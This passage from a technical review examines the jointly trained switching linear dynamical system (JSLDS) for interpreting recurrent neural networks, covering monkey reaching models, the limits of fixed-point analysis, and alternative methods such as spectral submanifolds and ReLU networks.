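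The result is less informative about switching, because adding up one stream is a linear operation and the context never changes during a trial. Mante and colleagues had found that the selection vector pointed in nearly the same direction all along each line, so the JSLDS probably needed little more than one linear system per context. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, also fitted linear models to brain recordings of monkeys doing the task and accurately captured the activity within each context. They could not tell whether context changes the recurrent dynamics or the inputs in the monkeys' brains, because models of the two mechanisms fitted equally well. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* also treats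 the question of which mechanism the brain uses as unsettled.

### Monkey reaching

For the third experiment, Smith and colleagues put the JSLDS inside a larger model of real neurons. Neurons communicate by brief electrical spikes, and the spikes during a single movement are so irregular that researchers usually average over many repetitions, which hides the differences between them. *Inferring single-trial neural population dynamics using sequential auto-encoders* (Pandarinath, O'Shea and colleagues, 2018) introduced Latent Factor Analysis via Dynamical Systems (LFADS) to recover the underlying activity on single trials.

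1. An encoder, itself an RNN, reads the spike counts of one trial forwards and backwards and compresses them into a starting state.
2. A second RNN, the generator, runs from that starting state with no further input.
3. A linear map turns the generator's state at each step into a smaller set of factors, and a second map with an exponential turns the factors into a firing rate for each neuron.
4. The model treats the recorded spikes as random draws at those rates, and training adjusts all the parts to make the recorded spikes likely.

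Although the model receives no data about the monkey's hand, Pandarinath and colleagues used its inferred firing rates to predict hand velocity with an average $R^2$ of 0.90, compared with 0.66 from smoothed spikes. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo later used the same recordings. The model's generator is a trained RNN and as hard to understand as any other, so they replaced it with a co-trained GRU and JSLDS of 100 dimensions, either of which could then generate the firing rates.

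The data came from 202 neurons in the motor and premotor cortex of one monkey, which made straight and curved reaches through a maze on a screen. There were 2,296 trials covering 108 kinds of reach. The model divided each 900-millisecond trial into 5-millisecond steps, so the JSLDS had to run for 180 steps, far more than in the artificial tasks. Smith and colleagues did not report the relative error for this experiment, but the JSLDS stays close to the RNN in the sample trials they show.

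The expansion points varied slightly, but the eigenvalues and eigenvectors were the same at every step of every trial, so the JSLDS had learned a single linear system for all 108 kinds of reach. Since the generator receives no input during a trial, the differences between reaches must come from the starting state. This fits an earlier test by Pandarinath and colleagues, who divided the reaches into 19 groups by target direction and trained LFADS with one group held out at a time. The model still produced the usual rotating activity for the held-out reaches.

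Those rotations offered a way to check the linear system. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, had found that activity in the motor cortex rotates briefly during a reach, even though the reach itself isn't rhythmic. They found the rotations with a method of their own, jPCA. It first reduces the activity to its main patterns of variation, six in their study, and then fits

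$$\dot{x} = M_{\text{skew}}\, x, \qquad M_{\text{skew}} = -M_{\text{skew}}^{\top},$$

where $x$ is the reduced activity and $\dot{x}$ its rate of change. A matrix with this symmetry has purely imaginary eigenvalues, so it can describe rotation but no growth or decay. Each pair of eigenvalues gives the speed of a rotation, and the matching eigenvectors give the plane in which it happens. In the data of Churchland and colleagues, the strongest plane captured 28 per cent of the variance on average, and the activity turned in the same direction for every kind of reach.

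Smith and colleagues applied jPCA to the states of the co-trained RNN and compared its planes with those from the complex eigenvectors of the JSLDS. Four of the top five JSLDS planes resembled the first four jPCA planes, and their frequencies also agreed closely. Each JSLDS frequency comes from the angle by which a complex eigenvalue rotates the state in one time step. A rotation at 2.5 cycles per second, about the fastest in the 2012 study, turns the state by 4.5 degrees every 5 milliseconds.

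The match between the planes was good but not exact. Smith and colleagues consider smallest angles of 30 to 40 degrees a high overlap. Two random planes in 100 dimensions would have a smallest angle of around 80 degrees, or less if the activity fills only a few of those dimensions. The frequencies provide a further check, because activity could rotate at different speeds in overlapping planes.

Both analyses were of the same artificial generator, so their agreement is evidence that the JSLDS describes the generator correctly, not separate evidence about the monkey's brain. Pandarinath and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions about biological networks from the generator's structure.

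Smith and colleagues trained LFADS with the same settings but without co-training. Its generator also had just one fixed point and one linear system, so on this dataset the JSLDS never had to switch.

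## What the method leaves uncertain, and what later studies of fixed points found

In the 2021 experiments, the JSLDS closely tracked the networks trained alongside it. It is less certain that the method would explain other networks equally well, partly because of how Smith and colleagues measured the improvement and partly because of doubts about fixed points.

### Co-training changes the network

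When Smith and colleagues compared errors on the two artificial tasks, they changed both the network they linearised and the way they chose the points. The error may have fallen because the expansion network chooses better points, because co-training made the RNN easier to linearise, or for both reasons. The paper gives no error for the older method on a co-trained RNN, or for an expansion network trained on an ordinary RNN with frozen weights. Co-training that started from an already trained GRU doesn't separate the causes either, because the GRU's saddles disappeared in the same run in which the error fell.

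On context-dependent addition, the fixed points hardly changed while the error fell about fortyfold. The fall may reflect a more linear network rather than a better choice of points, because two networks can have the same fixed points and eigenvalues and still differ in how close to linear they are. For example, an invented one-unit network, $h_t = \tanh(h_{t-1})$, has a fixed point at 0 with a slope of 1. From a state of 0.5 it moves to 0.462, whereas the linearisation at 0 predicts 0.5, an error of 8 per cent. From 0.05, the same linearisation is off by less than 0.1 per cent. A network could therefore look far more linear simply because its activity is ten times smaller and its readout weights are ten times larger.

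The training loss does not rule this out. Both penalties are squared distances, so they shrink along with the activity. Smith and colleagues put no penalty on large weights in the memory task and only a very light one in the addition task. It is not known whether their co-trained networks did this.

How much this matters depends on what the network is for. Neuroscientists who train networks to suggest hypotheses can reasonably prefer one that is easier to interpret, and on two of the three datasets co-training left the fixed-point solution largely unchanged. But co-training could mislead someone who wants to understand an existing network. On the three-bit memory task, a JSLDS co-trained from the finished GRU would have led them to marginally stable points where the original GRU had saddles.

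Smith and colleagues also propose using the JSLDS to find the limits of fixed-point analysis. They expect its approximation to break down only if switching between linearisations around fixed points cannot describe the dynamics well. Because the JSLDS is co-trained with the recurrent network, a small error shows only that some network can do the task in this way, not that networks ordinarily do. A large error that remained after training would suggest that such switching describes the dynamics poorly, provided that the expansion network had trained properly.

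### Eigenvalues of size 1

The Hartman–Grobman theorem is the usual justification for linearising at a fixed point. For a network that updates in discrete steps, the theorem applies when the Jacobian at the fixed point is invertible and has no eigenvalue of magnitude 1, which makes the fixed point hyperbolic. In some region around that point, a continuous distortion of the state space turns the network's paths into those of the linear system, so a saddle in the linear system is also a saddle in the network.

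The 2021 solutions are at or near the case the theorem excludes, since the addition network had an eigenvalue of 1 and the memory network had several close to 1. At an eigenvalue of 1, the terms that linearisation drops determine how states move. For $h_t = \tanh(h_{t-1})$, every state stays where it is under the linearisation at 0, but in the full system a state that starts at 0.5 falls to about 0.22 in 25 steps. The update $h_t = h_{t-1} + h_{t-1}^3$ has the same linearisation at 0, but its nonzero states move away from 0.

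An eigenvalue slightly below 1 satisfies the theorem's condition, but the region in which the linear approximation holds may be very small. For example, with $h_t = 0.975\,h_{t-1} + h_{t-1}^3$, the state returns to 0 only if it starts within about 0.16 of 0.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but say that non-hyperbolic points have not seemed to cause major trouble in practice and that co-training may ease the concern by favouring networks that linearise well. Their measurements of relative error are a better answer, because they show the size of the error over whole trials. The theorem describes the kind of motion near a fixed point but does not bound that error. In the hyperbolic tangent example, a state of 0.05 falls only to 0.049 in 25 steps, so the linear prediction would be accurate enough for a trial of that length. It would be unreliable for much longer runs, or for states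 well outside the range that the network visited in training.

In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues object more broadly that a linear approximation is valid near a fixed point but not near a slow point. Even near a hyperbolic fixed point, they add, it is valid only in a region without other fixed points or cycles. They are right if "valid" means that the linear system has the same kind of dynamics as the network. A Taylor expansion at a slow point can still be numerically accurate for a while, but it may not predict where the state eventually ends up.

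Their alternative keeps the curvature. A spectral submanifold is a smooth, usually curved surface that passes through a fixed point and lines up there with chosen eigenvectors, typically the slowest. A state that starts on the surface stays on it, and nearby states converge to it quickly if it is attracting. After a short initial phase, motion along the surface therefore describes the whole network. For a one-dimensional surface with position $\eta$, they fitted

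$$\frac{d\eta}{dt} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} a_i\,\eta^i$$

to simulated runs, which reduced a network of 100 units to a single equation.

This network performed a version of the context-dependent task in which the output only had to match the sign of the relevant input. Without sensory input, the supposed line attractor was a slow curve leading to one stable fixed point. With input, the curve held two stable points, one for each choice, and an unstable point between them. The input moved the unstable point along the curve, which enlarged the range of starting states that led to the correct choice. One weak input directly pushed the network's state along the curve towards the wrong choice, but the network could still settle on the right one.

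This mechanism differs from a selection vector that feeds evidence into a line attractor, but it doesn't refute the 2021 analysis. Smith and colleagues' network had to output a running total at every step, and a network that moves towards one of two end states cannot do that for long. Marraffa and colleagues also held the sensory evidence constant at its actual value, while Smith and colleagues set it to zero, so the two groups could have found different fixed points even in the same network.

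Their point about robustness applies more directly. Small changes to a network can destroy a continuous line or ring of exact fixed points. In a 256-unit network that had to remember an angle, the apparent ring of slow points consisted of one stable and one unstable fixed point, joined by two slow paths. Any remembered angle on such a ring eventually drifts to the stable point, but slowly enough for the network to do its task. The lines of expansion points in the 2021 addition network are probably also made of slow points, not exact fixed points. The difference hardly matters over 25 steps, but a linear model with an eigenvalue of 1 would overstate how long the memory lasts.

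The submanifold method requires the user to know the approximate location of at least one fixed point. Marraffa and colleagues consider applying it to noisy brain recordings promising but not straightforward.

### Solutions that do not rely on fixed-point attractors

Everything so far assumes that the network uses its fixed or slow points to do the task. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed that a network need not use them. They studied three tasks: context-dependent integration, three-bit memory and remembering an angle. The first two are versions of the artificial tasks in the 2021 paper.

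They first trained a reference network in the ordinary way. They then trained a second network on the task loss plus a penalty for resembling the first. The penalty was based on

$$r^2(X, Y) = 1 - \min_M \frac{\|XM - Y\|^2}{\|Y\|^2},$$

where $X$ is the activity of the new network, $Y$ is that of the reference network, and $M$ is the best linear map from one to the other. Before the comparison, they removed the part of the activity that drives the output, because two networks that both solve the task must agree there. The direction of prediction matters. If the penalty had instead measured how well the reference activity predicts the new activity, the second network could have kept the old solution and hidden it among a lot of irrelevant activity. A third network then had to differ from both of the others.

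The penalised networks solved the integration task with oscillations. Their fixed points were unstable, and the state did not keep the running total by moving along a line of them. The two contexts differed in the shape of the path through state space, whereas in ordinary networks they occupy separate regions. On the three-bit memory task, the second network had no fixed points that stabilised any of the eight output states. The third had an unstable fixed point at each corner of the cube.

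These solutions produced slightly but noticeably imperfect outputs on the three-bit memory task, and ordinary networks usually performed better under the training conditions. With very noisy inputs, however, the third network outperformed the ordinary ones on both tasks, which suggests that the alternatives are not just poor copies of the usual solution.

Qian and Pehlevan's results for ordinary networks are at least as important for the JSLDS. They trained 40 such networks per task, using ten random seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. On the integration task, all 40 found the familiar line attractors. On the three-bit memory task, a linear map could perfectly predict any ordinary network's activity from any other's, and the reference network had the usual cube of stable points with saddles between them. Fixed-point analysis is therefore likely to work well for networks trained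 in the standard way on these tasks. Qian and Pehlevan caution that they studied simple, single tasks whose standard solutions already use attractors, and that other tasks, such as timing, produce more varied solutions.

Assuming that a network computes with fixed points is riskier when the network is a model of a brain. Qian and Pehlevan point to recordings in which the activity that carries a memory keeps changing. But recordings from animals doing context-dependent tasks agree better with Qian and Pehlevan's ordinary networks, which represent the relevant quantities in stable directions. Co-training would not help a researcher discover oscillating solutions like those they found, because its largest penalty favors the fixed-point structure that they had to push their networks away from.

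The JSLDS can describe some oscillating networks. The model of monkey reaching, for example, rotated around a single fixed point, and one linear system described it well. The penalised networks are harder to describe because their fixed points are unstable. A linear system at such a point spirals outwards without limit, so only the nonlinear terms can keep the oscillation at a steady size.

### Cycles and exact linear regions

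Searches for fixed points can miss cycles, such as steady oscillations. In a network that updates in steps, a $k$-cycle is a set of $k$ states that the network visits in turn, over and over. For example, the made-up network $h_t = -\tanh(2h_{t-1})$ has only one fixed point, at 0, and it repels nearby states. From any other starting state, the network ends up alternating between about 0.9575 and −0.9575. A search for fixed points would find 0 but miss this alternation. The JSLDS could not easily use the two states of the cycle as expansion points, because each is about 1.915 away from the next and the fixed-point penalty includes the square of that distance.

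Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* that existing techniques for finding fixed points, including numerical searches and co-training a switching linear system, often scale poorly with the number of dimensions, give only approximate results and are not designed to detect cycles. The last two criticisms clearly apply to the JSLDS. The first fits numerical searches better, since a trained expansion network returns its point in a single pass. They made these criticisms in a sentence about related work and did not test the JSLDS.

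Their own solution was to use a different kind of network. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units is exactly linear, apart from a constant, for as long as the same units stay active. The state space therefore divides into regions, each with its own linear system:

$$z_t = A_k z_{t-1} + b, \qquad z_k^* = (I - A_k)^{-1} b.$$

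The second equation gives $z_k^*$, the only possible fixed point of region $k$. If $z_k^*$ lies inside the region, it is a true fixed point; otherwise the region has none. A network of 100 units can have up to $2^{100}$ regions, or more than $10^{30}$, which is too many to check one by one. Eisenmann and colleagues introduced a search that locates fixed points and cycles exactly and takes many orders of magnitude less time than checking every region.

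*From Redundancy to Minimality* (Tamura and Tanaka, 2026) uses networks in which only a few units are ReLUs and the rest are linear, which limits the number of regions. With ten ReLUs there are at most 1,024. The linear system in each region is exact, so the region a state belongs to determines which linearisation to use, and no expansion network is needed.

Networks with very few ReLUs are the easiest to interpret but the hardest to train, so Tamura and Tanaka trained a network with ten ReLUs and then simplified it.

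1. Record which regions the trained network visits, and calculate which of them contain a fixed point.
2. Replace one ReLU after another with a linear unit, which merges neighbouring regions, but never merge two regions that contain different fixed points.
3. Retrain the simplified network, with the original as its teacher, while the chosen ReLUs gradually become linear.

Under their assumptions, each region holds at most one fixed point, so a network with $Q$ fixed points needs at least $Q$ regions. Once it has only $Q$ regions, no more can be merged. On the three-bit memory with six ReLUs, direct training produced a minimal model in about 29 per cent of runs from 30 random seeds, and the new procedure raised the success rate to 78 per cent. On a two-bit version with four ReLUs, the rate rose from 48 to 92 per cent. The gains were much smaller on some other problems, such as a chaotic system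 with nine fixed points, where the rate rose from 3 to 8 per cent.

The simplified three-bit networks had all eight memory states in the right places but only about 41 per cent of the expected saddles. The larger networks they came from had 28 per cent of the saddles, but generally produced more accurate outputs. None of these figures can be compared with the JSLDS's relative error on the same task.

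Tamura and Tanaka removed the approximation, but only for networks built in this way. Their procedure cannot be used to explain an existing GRU, and it changes the network, since the final model is a retrained simplification of the original. Their bound also assumes that $I - A_k$ is invertible, so $A_k$ cannot have an eigenvalue of exactly 1 in any region. This excludes an exact line attractor, the idealised form of the mechanism in the 2021 addition task. The JSLDS still has an advantage in that case because its expansion point varies continuously.

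### Scale and later use

In the 2021 paper, Smith and colleagues tested the method on RNNs with 100 or 128 units, using tasks that researchers already understood fairly well. They single out the expansion network as the part to refine because its expansion points were scattered, and they suggest an extra penalty or an architecture designed for the task. The scatter did little harm in their experiments, but a user has to check that the points in a cluster share a linear system before counting the cluster as one fixed point.

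In their broader impact statement, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo wrote that understanding how RNNs compute could eventually help people bound a model's expected behaviour, identify biases and make models more robust to adversarial inputs. They foresaw no immediate consequences for society.

In neuroscience, explaining a network may not explain the data it was trained on. Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath (2022), in *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models*, wrote that it was unclear how well the JSLDS would recover the dynamics behind recordings, compared with standard RNNs. Their own tests of models similar to LFADS, trained on spikes simulated from a three-dimensional chaotic system, give reason for caution. A neural ordinary differential equation, which learns the rate of change of the state, reproduced the activity with three dimensions,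 while models with a GRU as the generator needed about ten to do as well.

Larger GRUs reproduced the activity well but added dynamics that the real systems lacked. At best, the true states explained 69 per cent of the variance in the GRU's states, compared with 94 per cent for the three-dimensional alternative. The GRUs' behaviour around their fixed points also differed from that of the real systems. A JSLDS could therefore describe such a GRU perfectly and still misrepresent the brain.

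Researchers still look for fixed points after training. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) analysed 20 trained networks, each with 100 units, that switched between four rhythms. They found that shifts in average activity moved the networks close to different unstable fixed points. In *JEDI*, Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026) trained a model that generates a separate set of RNN weights for each trial of recorded activity. When they searched these networks for slow points, they recovered the approximate ring of the simulated network that had produced the data.

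Abulikemu, Radmard and colleagues (2025), in *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network*, trained networks on working-memory tasks, constrained by brain scans of individual people, some of whom had schizophrenia. Networks based on a more differentiated brain organisation settled into more stable states during the memory delay, with smaller leading eigenvalues. The study used the older approach rather than co-training. Whether or not this was the reason, co-training would have been a poor fit because it can change the stability being compared.

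*Improved interpretability in LFADS models using a learned, context-dependent per-trial bias* takes another approach to LFADS, keeping an ordinary GRU and restricting how a constant input to it can vary from trial to trial. These studies show that the older search is still in use, but there are too few of them to show how often other researchers have applied the JSLDS.
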